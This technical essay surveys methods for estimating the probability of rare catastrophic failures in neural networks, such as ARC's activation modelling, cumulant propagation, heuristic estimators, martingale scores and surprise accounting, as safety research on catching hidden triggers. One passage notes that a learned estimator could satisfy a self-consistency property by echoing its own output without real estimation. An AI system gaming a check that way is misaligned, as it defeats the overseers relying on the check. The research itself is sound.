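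Ordinary autoencoders estimate this average by sampling. The three researchers prove that one can calculate it, up to a small rounding error, if each step of the network is non-linear in only one direction. The loss then depends only on how the activations vary along a few directions at a time. Along any direction, each feature adds an independent random amount, and convolution combines the distributions of these amounts into the distribution of their sum. The time this takes grows exponentially with the number of directions the encoder uses for each feature, so that number has to be small.

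Suppose ten features are each active on one input in 100, each adds 1 to the same direction when active, and a downstream unit fires only if the total exceeds 4. At least five features must be active together, and the convolution gives this a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or about once in 41 million random samples. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance would give a probability near 10⁻³⁵.

The construction has not been tested experimentally, and its designers list several obstacles to using it. It assumes independence, which is a much stronger assumption than the common hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions. Each step can be non-linear in only one direction, so an ordinary layer with 1,000 neurons becomes about 1,000 steps, and the designers expect the accumulated error to be unacceptable. Even a step that does nothing can introduce error, because minimising the bound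 doesn't exactly reproduce the starting distribution when two on-or-off features point in nearly the same direction.

### Why the usual loss neglects the tail

Calculating the loss instead of sampling it makes rare events visible to training, but they still have almost no influence. Suppose an event has a true probability of 10⁻⁹ and the model gives it 10⁻¹². If the model is otherwise correct, the divergence is

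10⁻⁹ × log₂(1000) + (1 − 10⁻⁹) × log₂((1 − 10⁻⁹)/(1 − 10⁻¹²)) ≈ 9.97 × 10⁻⁹ − 1.44 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 8.5 × 10⁻⁹ bits per input.

By comparison, a model that gives a fair coin a 50.1% chance of heads has a divergence of 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ bits. Correcting that error of a tenth of a percentage point in training therefore reduces the divergence about 340 times as much as correcting a thousandfold error in the tail. Even a tail estimate of 10⁻³⁰ would raise the divergence there to only about 7 × 10⁻⁸ bits.

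The loss also penalises underestimates less than overestimates by the same factor, although underestimates are more dangerous. If the model gives the event a probability of 10⁻⁶, which is a thousand times too high, the divergence is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ bits, about 170 times the divergence when the probability is a thousand times too low. A model with limited capacity can therefore reach a lower loss by understating the tail than by overstating it.

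Small errors can also multiply from layer to layer. If each of 20 layers halves the weight of the activations that lead to the event, the final estimate is about a million times too low. Yet for an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹, the largest mismatch at any layer is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits. In general, a small divergence at every layer does not guarantee an accurate final estimate, because the first and third of three distributions can be far apart even when each is close to the second.

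ARC gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which might be very useful for estimating the chance of a catastrophe but almost useless for describing typical inputs, so an autoencoder would probably not learn it. ARC would like to replace the divergence with a loss that is more sensitive to differences affecting the probability of catastrophe, and calls defining one a major open question. Weighting each activation vector by its chance of leading to the event would require already knowing that chance, which is what the estimator is supposed to find.

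In 2026 Parulekar and Liu introduced the shifted-power Bregman loss, which responds to relative errors and, unlike the Itakura–Saito loss, stays finite when an estimate is zero. It compares an estimate with the true probability, so researchers can use it to grade estimators on events whose probabilities they already know, but not to measure disagreement between layers without labels.

### A network that computes the same thing twice

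ARC considers the layer-by-layer scheme itself fundamentally flawed, so a better loss would not be enough. One of ARC's two reasons is that each layer's model does not retain how the network computed that layer's values.

Let h be a function that outputs 1 on half of all inputs, in a pattern too scrambled for any efficient model to predict. The first layer of a network takes x and passes on both x and y = h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the result equals y, so the network always outputs 1. But the model of the first layer can't represent the connection between x and y, so it has to treat y as an independent coin flip. At the second layer, h(x) then appears to match y only half the time, and the estimated probability that the network outputs 1 is 0.5.

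The error can grow with the number of bits. If h outputs 30 scrambled bits, the estimate for an event that always happens is 2⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻⁹.

The mismatch at the first layer shows that something is missing. In the one-bit version, the mismatch is 1 bit because the model gives each value of y half the probability it should have conditional on x. But the developer can't tell from this whether the final estimate is wrong. A network that computed y but didn't use it afterwards would have the same mismatch and no error in its output.

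Comparing two decompositions of the network is more informative in this case. If the developer treats both layers as a single step and runs ten random inputs through it, the output is 1 every time. If the layer-by-layer estimate of 0.5 were right, this would happen with probability 1/1,024. Ten samples are enough here because the event is common. If the network flagged an output only when this check passed and several rare conditions also held, the merged version would usually give ten zeros. A correct network with a much smaller p would usually do the same, so ten samples would not distinguish the two.

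ARC's remedy is to have the estimator detect that the two layers perform the same computation. It can then represent h(x) by one coin flip that both layers share, which gives the correct answer, 1. This requires modeling the activations of all layers together instead of one layer at a time.

### When full consistency prevents a good estimate

ARC's other objection applies to modelling all the activations together. In a real run, the activations are always consistent with one another, because they all come from the same input. A network could compute some value twice and raise an alarm if the two copies differ. A model that assigns probability to inconsistent activations would predict alarms that never occur, so its estimates could be unrelated to the network's real behaviour.

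The alternative is to allow only consistent activations. The estimate can then be above zero only if a triggering input exists.

For the function on N inputs that is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or 1 on a single input, a fully consistent estimator therefore generally has to answer 0 instead of the reasonable 1/(2N). The estimate 1/(2N) is never exactly right, but its squared error is always 1/(4N²). Answering 0 gives an average squared error of 1/(2N²), so full consistency doubles the average squared error here.

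In place of a distribution, ARC could keep moments (the averages of the activations and of their products), but these may not fit any distribution. For example, suppose that three activations are each +1 or −1, and that an estimator gives the product of each pair an average of −0.5. The square of their sum then averages 3 + 6 × (−0.5) = 0. No distribution has these moments, because the sum of three odd numbers is odd, so its square is always at least 1. Checking only that the average of the square isn't negative would not detect this error.

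An estimator that tests only whether squares have non-negative averages won't detect the contradiction. ARC gives the sum-of-squares algorithm, an optimisation method that works with moments of this kind, as an example of what such an estimator might look like. For the function on N inputs, the estimator could record 1/(2N) as the average of f without giving weight to any particular triggering input. If someone points out a specific inconsistency among the moments, as with the repeated h(x), the estimator has to revise its estimates of those moments.

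### Splitting the last layer of a small language model

Wu and Hilton tested a much simpler form of activation modelling, the quadratic logit decomposition described earlier, which makes its only approximation at the last layer. The method first rescales the 512 activations in each vector so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then splits each vector into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder, and recombines the parts as if they were independent. The program doesn't have to build the billions of combinations one by one. For a given remainder, the lengths of the first part that give the target token the highest logit form a single interval, so the program can sort the lengths and count how many fall inside it.

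The choice of direction determines how much the method gains. Suppose each part is a single Gaussian number and the target token wins when a weighted sum of the two is large enough. For a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹:

| Influence on the result | Samples needed for a hit |
|---|---|
| Only one part matters | About 10⁹, as in ordinary sampling |
| One part counts twice as much as the other | About 100,000 |
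| Both parts count equally | About 32,000 |

A single direction has to balance the influence of the other 511. Wu and Hilton therefore use the shortest vector, after rescaling, that gives the target token the highest logit. If the activations were Gaussian, the event would be most likely to happen this way.

The experiments used eight types of random input, including strings of hexadecimal characters, Python code and English words, with up to 256 target tokens for each. The true probabilities came from 4.3 billion runs of each model on each type of input. The table shows the average Itakura–Saito loss, for which lower is better. Ordinary sampling with 65,536 runs would almost never produce these tokens, so the best constant estimate is used in its place. The Gaussian method fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

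| Model | Constant | Gaussian gap | Quadratic logit decomposition | Importance sampling, independent tokens | Importance sampling, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Quadratic logit decomposition beat the constant and the Gaussian method on average, but lost to both forms of importance sampling. Among the 24 combinations of model and input type, it beat both forms of importance sampling only once, for Spanish text in the one-layer model. Its advantage over the constant was smaller in the larger models. On hexadecimal strings in the four-layer model, its loss was 2.43, barely better than the constant's 2.48.

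When Wu and Hilton increased the number of samples well beyond 65,536, the method improved but then levelled off at a loss still worse than importance sampling's. The effect of an unbalanced split would have kept shrinking as samples accumulated, so they attribute the plateau to the assumption of independence. The losses in the table also make every method look better than it is, because Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities of other tokens to rescale the estimates before scoring them. A developer facing an unknown rare event could not do that.

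A developer could repeat the calculation with several directions. If the two parts were independent for every direction, the estimates would differ only by sampling noise, so a large disagreement would show that independence fails for at least one direction. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because the same dependence could distort all the estimates in a similar way.

Parulekar and Liu's version of multilevel splitting fits a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, to each rescaled activation. It measures progress towards the event by how far the target token's score exceeds the highest score among the other tokens. In tuning runs, Gaussian distributions typically gave about five times the loss of comparable Student-t ones. The method had smaller errors in log probability than quadratic logit decomposition at all three model sizes, but the older method did better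 on losses that penalize underestimates heavily, because the older method tends to overestimate. The new method still treats the rescaled activations as independent. Parulekar and Liu attribute some of its worst underestimates, especially on hexadecimal strings, to a poor match in the tail of the fitted distribution.

Importance sampling performed best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, but they remain interested in activation models because developers could train a network to lower an activation-based estimate without finding inputs that trigger the event. Training a network to lower an importance-sampling estimate means finding such inputs and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training.

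### Cumulants in wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger results for a simpler kind of network, multilayer perceptrons with random weights and Gaussian inputs. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of Wu and Hilton.) The method extends moment matching by tracking cumulants, which are combinations of moments. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the covariance, and the third measures skew. For a Gaussian, the third and all higher cumulants are zero.

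In the two-input ReLU example, the sum s is strongly skewed, with a third cumulant of 0.653. The leading correction for this skew raises the estimated probability that s exceeds 6 from 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 7.3 × 10⁻⁹, which is 49 times higher but still about 1,500 times too low. The same correction gives −0.0022 for the probability that s is below −2. No distribution has negative probabilities, so these cumulants can behave like the inconsistent moments ARC has in mind.

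Wide networks suit the method much better, because each neuron adds up many values and the sum is close to Gaussian. A sum of 256 ReLU outputs has a skewness of 0.10, compared with 1.16 for the sum of two. The algorithm goes through the network as follows:

1. Choose the highest order of cumulant to track, K, and start with the known cumulants of the Gaussian input.
2. At each multiplication by a weight matrix, transform the cumulants by an exact formula.
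3. At each activation function, such as ReLU, approximate the function by a series of polynomials suited to nearly Gaussian inputs, and use the leading terms to update the cumulants.
4. At the output, report the first cumulant as the expected value.

In the third step, the algorithm calculates terms separately when the same neuron appears more than once in a cumulant. In a wide network, the covariance of two different neurons is small, so the neglected terms are tiny. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. When Wu and colleagues removed this separate calculation, together with a related correction, the error no longer fell as width increased.

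With both corrections, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ for networks of width n. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, their fastest version needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and errors averaged over random weights. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, sampling needed about 1,000 times as much computation to match the method with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as much with four. With eight hidden layers and K = 4, the method did worse than sampling. Its advantage in running time was generally smaller than its advantage in computation, which Wu and colleagues attribute largely to unoptimised code.

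The rare-event test replaced the network's last activation function with a check of whether its input exceeded 3, and used K = 3. The cumulant method then took about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with the same amount of arithmetic becomes worse than always answering zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The cumulant method's relative error stayed under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around 2 × 10⁻⁶, where sampling would need more than six million runs for the same accuracy. It beat every alternative down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, below which no method did significantly better than always answering zero.

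Two of the alternatives help explain this result. One used samples to measure the mean and variance of the final value and then assumed a Gaussian. Using the calculated mean and variance instead gave similar results, so most of the error came from leaving out the higher cumulants. The other also measured the third cumulant from samples. It did better, but not as well as calculating that cumulant from the weights.

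These are relative errors averaged over groups of random networks with similar probabilities, 205 networks in all. They show that a structural estimate can have a small relative error even when the probability is far too small to estimate by sampling. But the weights were random, so the networks contained no hidden trigger or other structure that training might have selected.

Cumulant estimates change smoothly with the weights, so they can serve as a training loss. Wu and colleagues trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, using calculated means and covariances instead of samples. They stacked the two networks into one and gave both halves the same input, so that the calculation tracked the correlation between their outputs. The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on samples. One possible reason is that the formulas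 have good guarantees only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random. Another is that random sampling errors partly cancel over many training steps, while errors in a calculated loss can be systematic.

This experiment did not involve a rare failure, so it doesn't show that training on such estimates makes rare failures rarer. Wu and colleagues expect that it could, because the calculated loss would include dangerous events that never appear in a training sample. For trained networks, they suggest treating the weights as a structured part that training selected plus a random remainder, and they conjecture that the estimator will need a record of the training process. The Alignment Research Center has launched a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve on its algorithms for random networks.

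### Hand-written rules and learned estimators

All the estimators in these experiments are hand-designed. Quadratic logit decomposition and the Student-t method fit some of their parameters to sampled activations, and cumulant propagation calculates everything from the weights. None of them learns its rules by reducing disagreement between layers. The analytic autoencoder comes closest, because training would adjust its features to reduce a bound on the mismatch, but it exists only in theory. It would also have to learn a separate model for each network, whereas an estimator that could replace labels would learn from many networks how to describe a new one.

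Such an estimator could learn correlations that the hand-written rules miss, but a low training loss would be only weak evidence that its tail estimates are accurate. Suppose p is 10⁻⁹ and the estimator describes the first layer correctly, except that it assigns the activations that lead to the catastrophe a thousandth of their true probability. This error adds only 8.5 × 10⁻⁹ bits to the loss at that layer. If the estimator then handles every later layer perfectly, those layers add nothing to the loss, and the estimate at each of them is 10⁻¹².

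Training all the layers at once would be worse if the estimator could reduce its loss by changing the earlier distribution to suit the later one. Bellman residual minimisation has the same weakness when it adjusts both sides of its equation. ARC's procedure avoids this by fitting the layers in order and holding each one fixed while it fits the next. The developer can also check the early layers against real activations, but a random sample will almost never include activations that lead to a one-in-a-billion event.

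## Requiring that estimates not predict their own revisions

When an event is too rare to check an estimate by random sampling, a developer can still analyse the network further and estimate again. The new estimate will usually differ from the old one, but the expected change should be zero. Suppose an estimator gives 10⁻⁹ for a failure today, and also estimates that its answer after next week's analysis will average 10⁻⁶. Then its answer today should already be 10⁻⁶. This follows from the law of iterated expectations, which says that today's estimate equals the average of tomorrow's, taken over everything one might learn in between. A sequence of estimates that obeys the law is called a martingale. Comparing earlier estimates with later ones requires no labels.

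### An estimator that takes arguments

Christiano and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to mathematical quantities. Their heuristic estimator, G, is a hypothetical program that takes a precisely defined quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, and outputs an estimate G(Y | Π). An argument is a piece of analysis, such as a partial calculation of Y. G doesn't look for arguments itself, so ARC compares it to a proof checker, which only checks the proofs people submit. For a neural network, Y could be the failure probability p, and Π could contain everything analysts have worked out about the weights.

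The paper's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. With no arguments, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof π₁₀₁ that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A second proof, π₁₀₂, that the sixth decimal digit of √102 is 4 lowers it to 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

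The fall from 90.5 to 90 does not break the rule. Before receiving π₁₀₂, the estimator could calculate that its next estimate would be 86 plus an unknown digit. The ten possible estimates, from 86 to 95, average 90.5.

### Iterated estimation and error orthogonality

Christiano and colleagues state this requirement as a property called iterated estimation. For every quantity Y, every set of arguments Π and every subset Π′ of Π,

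G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The inner G is given all the arguments in Π, and the outer G estimates the inner G's output from only those in Π′. In the example, G(G(Y | π₁₀₁, π₁₀₂) | π₁₀₁) must be 90.5.

A second property, error orthogonality, also covers errors that other estimates could predict. For all quantities X and Y, every set Π, and all subsets Π₁ and Π₂ of Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

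The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is an estimate of some other quantity X. If their product had a positive estimated average, we could improve the estimate of Y by adding a small multiple of the estimate of X. For instance, if an estimator tended to set p too low in networks where it found many active features, it could use its feature estimates to correct p.

The outer G must not have arguments that the inner estimate of Y lacked. Suppose X is the sixth digit of √101, both inner estimates use no arguments, and the outer G has π₁₀₁. It then estimates Y at 90.5 and the inner estimates at exactly 90 and 4.5, so the formula gives (90.5 − 90) × 4.5 = 2.25 instead of 0. The inner estimate's error is predictable only because the outer G has more information.

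Both properties have a weakness because they require G to estimate its own output. A program could detect any question of the form "What will G(Y | Π) be?" and return G(Y | Π′). It would satisfy iterated estimation without estimating anything better, and a learned estimator could learn to do the same in training. The properties are also little help in designing G, because even the simplest equation they imply contains G's own code. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the properties would rule out any estimators that already add up correctly and respect proofs.

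### Why accuracy was not an adequate replacement

To avoid the nested estimates, the paper tries replacing the outer G with an average over a known distribution of problems. An estimator f is X-accurate if the average of (Y − f(Y)) · X over that distribution is zero. With X = 1, the errors must average zero. With X = f(Y), the errors must be uncorrelated with the estimates, which is called self-accuracy.

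For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3c₂ leaves an error of 2c₁, which averages zero and is uncorrelated with 3c₂. But the error times c₁ averages 2, so the estimator is not c₁-accurate. Adding 2c₁ to it would make it exact.

Linear regression produces an estimator that is accurate for any chosen list of predictors, if one can calculate the coefficients. Christiano and colleagues show that calculating them can be infeasible even for two predictors. Their test problem is the average product of n correlated Gaussian variables with mean zero. This average is a sum with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs, and each term is a product of covariances. There are far too many terms to add up, so natural estimates add up selected groups of them. Combining two such estimates by regression requires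 knowing how many terms they share, and computing this is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logical formula. Sampling can approximate the overlap, but the method they analyse can take exponentially long when the two groups are nearly identical. They conjecture that no efficient method combines such estimates accurately.

In a second problem, accuracy conflicts with common sense. The permanent of a square matrix is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and column, so it can't be negative if no entry is negative. The paper combines three rough estimates of the permanent by regression, with a negative coefficient on the third. For a three-by-three matrix with a single 1 and eight zeros, the first two estimates are 0 and the third is positive, so the combined estimate is negative. Multiplying the first two estimates and dividing by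 the third gives a sensible answer for matrices with no negative entries when the third estimate is not zero, but this estimator fails the accuracy conditions.

The paper's broadest objection is that the choice of distribution seems arbitrary. Accuracy can also be a weak requirement for rare events. Suppose 999 of 1,000 networks have a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ and one has 10⁻³. An estimator that outputs the average, about 10⁻⁶, for every network is both 1-accurate and self-accurate, but its estimate is about 1,000 times too high for the 999 networks and 1,000 times too low for the dangerous one.

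Christiano and colleagues therefore reject accuracy as a substitute, but have not found a satisfactory replacement. They still think it plausible that some further property, together with adding up correctly and respecting proofs, would be enough to determine a reasonable estimator. They also leave open what G should do with cherry-picked arguments. For example, if Y is a sum and an argument calculates only its positive terms, it is unclear whether G should report their total or account for the selection. A red team that reports only alarming findings, or a developer who reports only reassuring ones, would create the same difficulty. By the time the paper appeared, ARC had mostly moved on to modelling activations.

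### A loss for predictable revisions

A developer can still train on a practical version of iterated estimation:

1. Take a network and a small set of arguments about it, and record the estimate a of its failure probability.
2. Add more arguments and record the new estimate b.
3. Repeat this for many networks.
4. Train a separate predictor to forecast b − a from information available at the first step, and penalise the estimator for whatever part of the change is predictable.

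If training could adjust both the earlier estimate a and the later estimate b, penalising the whole change, (b − a)², would be a mistake, because the easiest way to reduce the loss is never to revise. If training holds b fixed and adjusts only a, the squared loss is smallest when a equals the average of b given the earlier information. Temporal-difference learning also holds its later estimate fixed, but there the later estimate comes after another step in a process instead of after an added argument.

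This loss lies between the paper's two approaches. Like accuracy, it is an average over a chosen collection of problems, so the choice of collection is still arbitrary. Unlike accuracy, it compares the first estimate with a later one instead of the truth, so it needs no labels but can miss errors. For example, if neither set of arguments reveals a certain kind of trigger, both estimates can be far too low without any predictable change between them.

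In the extreme case, if an estimator outputs the same number, such as 0 or 0.3, for every network and every set of arguments, then b − a is always 0 and the loss is zero. Respect for proofs would rule out a constant estimator in the digits example, where the twentieth proof forces the answer to be 78. For a network with 20-bit inputs, about a million runs would likewise give a known final value. For 100-bit inputs, no one can finish the calculation, so the revisions may never reach a known value.

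### A small chance of a large revision

Suppose there is a 0.001 chance that further analysis will reveal structure that raises the estimate of p to 10⁻³. Later estimates can't be negative, so the present estimate must be at least

0.001 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.

If the analysis finds nothing and the later estimate is 10⁻⁹, the exact value today is 0.001 × 10⁻³ + 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the estimate will fall about a thousandfold. The average revision is still zero because the rare rise is large enough to offset these falls.

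Coherence at a single time allowed a rare event to have probability zero, whereas coherence over time gives a lower limit above zero in this example. The limit is above zero only because of the 0.001, which is itself an unanchored estimate. Changing it to 10⁻⁶ lowers the limit to 10⁻⁹. An estimator that always outputs zero also assigns zero probability to ever revising its answer, so it is coherent over time too.

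One could try to measure the 0.001 by counting how often past analyses revealed such structure. Ten cases in 10,000 earlier networks would give the figure some support, as long as the new network resembles the earlier ones and the analysts would recognise the structure again. If 1,000 earlier networks produced no cases, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 0.003, so the lower limit on p returns to 0.

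A network with p = 10⁻³ would almost certainly fail at least once in 10,000 random runs. If none of those runs fails, the chance of finding structure that would raise p to 10⁻³ drops from 0.001 to about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, and the lower limit it places on the present estimate falls to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The same runs barely change the chance of finding structure that would raise p to 10⁻⁶. If that chance is 0.001, the present estimate must still be at least about 10⁻⁹.

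The inequality can also be used to test an estimator. If today's estimate is 10⁻⁹, the chance of later revising it to 10⁻³ or more can be at most 10⁻⁶. Among 1,000 networks with that estimate, the chance of even one such revision is at most 0.001, so a single one would be strong evidence that the estimator had been too confident. But the test can't reveal structure that the later analysis also misses.

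Training on these revisions requires a loss that responds to ratios. Penalising predictable changes in the logarithm of the estimate would bring back the bias of logarithmic residuals between successive steps. In the example, it would put today's estimate at about 1.01 × 10⁻⁹, nearly 1,000 times too low. The Itakura–Saito loss works with b in place of the true probability, because the average loss is smallest when a equals the average of b. At a = 10⁻⁹ the average loss is about 1,000, compared with 6.9 at the correct estimate.

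But the shortage of rare cases remains. About 90% of batches of 100 networks would contain no upward revision, and each of those batches would push the estimate towards 10⁻⁹. Measuring the average of b to within 10% would require analysing about 100,000 networks, enough to include about 100 upward revisions.

### Logical induction

Since p is a property of a fixed program, logic settles whether a claim such as "p is above 10⁻⁶" is true, but nobody has had time to work out the answer. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proved that a computable procedure can assign probabilities to all such claims and revise them reasonably. They treat the probabilities as market prices, and anyone can buy or sell shares that, like the tickets in a Dutch book, pay $1 if a claim is true. Every day a slow deductive process adds to a list of proven statements, and the prices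 change.

A trader is a strategy for buying and selling these shares. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices, and the time it takes to compute them on day n must be at most polynomial in n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains in outline that a trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without bound while its possible losses stay bounded. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader exploits them. The theorem guarantees a computable logical inductor for every deductive process.

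This weakens de Finetti's requirement that no Dutch book exist. The inductor may be incoherent on any given day, as long as no efficient strategy can profit from this without limit. The criterion also restricts revisions, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every price must converge. If the price of a claim kept moving below 0.4 and back above 0.6, a trader could profit without limit by repeatedly buying low and selling high. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability.

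Logical inductors can learn patterns well before anyone proves the individual cases. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each input n, the claim "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is easy to write down but can be proved only by running the program. For all large enough n, the inductor gives the nth claim a high probability by day n, even if running the program on input n would take far longer.

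The theorem puts no useful limit on how long that finite time is. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees hold only in the limit, with poor bounds on how fast the estimates converge, and describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The criterion allows a badly wrong price on one claim for a limited number of days, because a trader can make only a limited profit from it. It therefore does not guarantee that the estimate of one network's p will be accurate on the day a developer has to decide whether to deploy that network.

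Rare events also make exploitation slow. Suppose the market prices one new claim each day at 10⁻⁹, and one in a million of these claims is true. A trader that can't tell which claims are true could buy one share of each. After a million days, it would have spent a tenth of a cent and would expect its first dollar. The strategy eventually makes money, but only after rare events have happened and the deductive process has confirmed them. Christiano and colleagues draw a related distinction between a logical inductor, which gives more weight to algorithms that have predicted well in the past, and G, which is meant to deduce its estimate from the arguments.

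### Testing the property in language models

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models revise their beliefs predictably as they reason. For each question, they recorded the probability at the start of the reasoning and again later, then fitted the line

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief.

The martingale score is the slope β₁, which should be zero if revisions are unpredictable. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, so the reasoning reinforces the model's initial leaning.

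The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two versions of Llama 4. The questions came from forecasting sites, from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and from decisions on whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself, with no special instructions, instructions to think critically, or instructions to defend its existing belief.

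With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations had positive scores. The averages, measured per reasoning step, were:

| Type of question | Average martingale score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | ±0.011 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.086 | ±0.012 |
| Contested opinions | 0.103 | ±0.013 |

A score of 0.037 is small for one step, but its effect can accumulate. If it applied at each of ten steps, beliefs that started at 0.4 and 0.6 would end about 0.29 apart instead of 0.2. Debate reduced the effect. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. Asking models to think critically made little difference overall.

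He and colleagues also compared the scores with accuracy. In forecasting, combinations with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. The line fitted to the step-by-step forecasting results gives a Brier score slightly better than that of always answering 50% when the martingale score is zero, and worse when it is 0.04. The relationship did not hold for paper acceptance, which the researchers attribute to noisy acceptance decisions. The forecasting result is a correlation between experimental conditions, so it doesn't show that training a model to lower its martingale score would improve its forecasts. He and colleagues propose such training as future work.

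The measured beliefs were GPT-4o's, not the models' own stated probabilities. GPT-4o read each piece of reasoning and gave a probability after every step, so the scores partly reflect how GPT-4o responds to arguments. Its ratings correlated with those of two human evaluators at 0.88 and 0.72, on about 20 questions each. Independent random errors in the ratings probably don't explain the positive scores, because an earlier rating that was too high by chance would tend to be followed by a lower one, which pushes the slope below zero.

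A slope of zero is also a weaker condition than the martingale property. If every belief rose by 0.1, the revisions would be completely predictable, but β₀ would account for them and the score would be zero. A model whose estimates never changed would also score zero.

The score is even less informative about rare events. Suppose the model's estimates start at 10⁻⁶ for half the questions and always rise to 10⁻³, while its estimates for the other half start at 0.5 and stay there. The martingale score is only −0.002, even though the model raises every rare-event estimate a thousandfold.

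## Scoring explanations by the surprise they leave

Comparing estimates with their later revisions can't reveal structure that every analysis has missed, but ARC has proposed a score that might show whether any remains. The score measures how improbable a network's behaviour still looks given an explanation of it, and adds a penalty for the explanation's complexity. Computing the score requires running the network but doesn't require labels, and a developer could train an explanation to lower the score. However, rare failures hardly change it, and ARC now works mainly with a different measure.

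### Two kinds of surprise

An outcome with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits of surprise. One head from a fair coin carries 1 bit, and thirty heads in a row carry 30. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation measures how much it relies on facts that could have been otherwise. If a gate in a circuit was equally likely to be AND or OR, relying on it being OR adds 1 bit. The surprise given the explanation measures how improbable the observed behaviour would be if everything the explanation leaves open were random.

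In related work on proofs, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) and wrote several proofs of lower bounds on its accuracy. Checking every input gives the tightest bound but makes the proof very long, while a trivial proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Proofs that use the network's structure fall between these extremes. ARC expects this approach to fail for large networks, because a proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between the parts, including interactions that play no role in the behaviour. A heuristic explanation instead relies on the presumption of independence. Its two kinds of surprise correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but both are measured in bits, so they can be added.

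### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight input bits. It has two halves, each a tree of seven AND and OR gates that reads all eight inputs, with NOT gates on some of the wires. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

Without an explanation, each output is a coin flip, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits of surprise. The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit and reduces the surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3), or 106.25 bits.

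The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. Paired wires therefore start as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. Nobody has yet noticed a pattern in the ANDs and ORs, so we treat them as random. A random pair of gates only partly preserves the opposition, so the correlation halves at each layer. After three layers it is −0.125, which raises the chance of a final TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. Recording the pattern for all 15 pairs takes 15 bits and saves 15.08.

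The last pattern is that the bottom half has an OR gate wherever the top half has an AND gate, and vice versa. Recording these seven pairs takes 7 bits. This pattern and the NOT gates together make the bottom half the exact negation of the top half, and a statement or its negation is always true.

| Explanation | Cost | Surprise left | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
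| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The final explanation happens to be a proof, but the method doesn't require one.

The third row shows a difficulty for an automated search. Recording the whole NOT pattern barely lowers the total, and recording only part of it may not lower the total at all. Recording only the eight pairs nearest the inputs would take 8 bits and raise the total to 115.25 bits. It would not reduce the surprise, because unknown NOT gates further along would cancel the correlation on average. A search that recorded one fact at a time, and kept it only if the total fell, would stop at the OR gate.

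### Knowing when to stop

A lower total is better, but a developer also needs to know when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC compares the total, which counts both the explanation and the surprise that remains, with the amount of optimisation used to select the network, also in bits. Picking the best of 1,024 random circuits, for example, applies 10 bits of optimisation. If the total equals the optimisation, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

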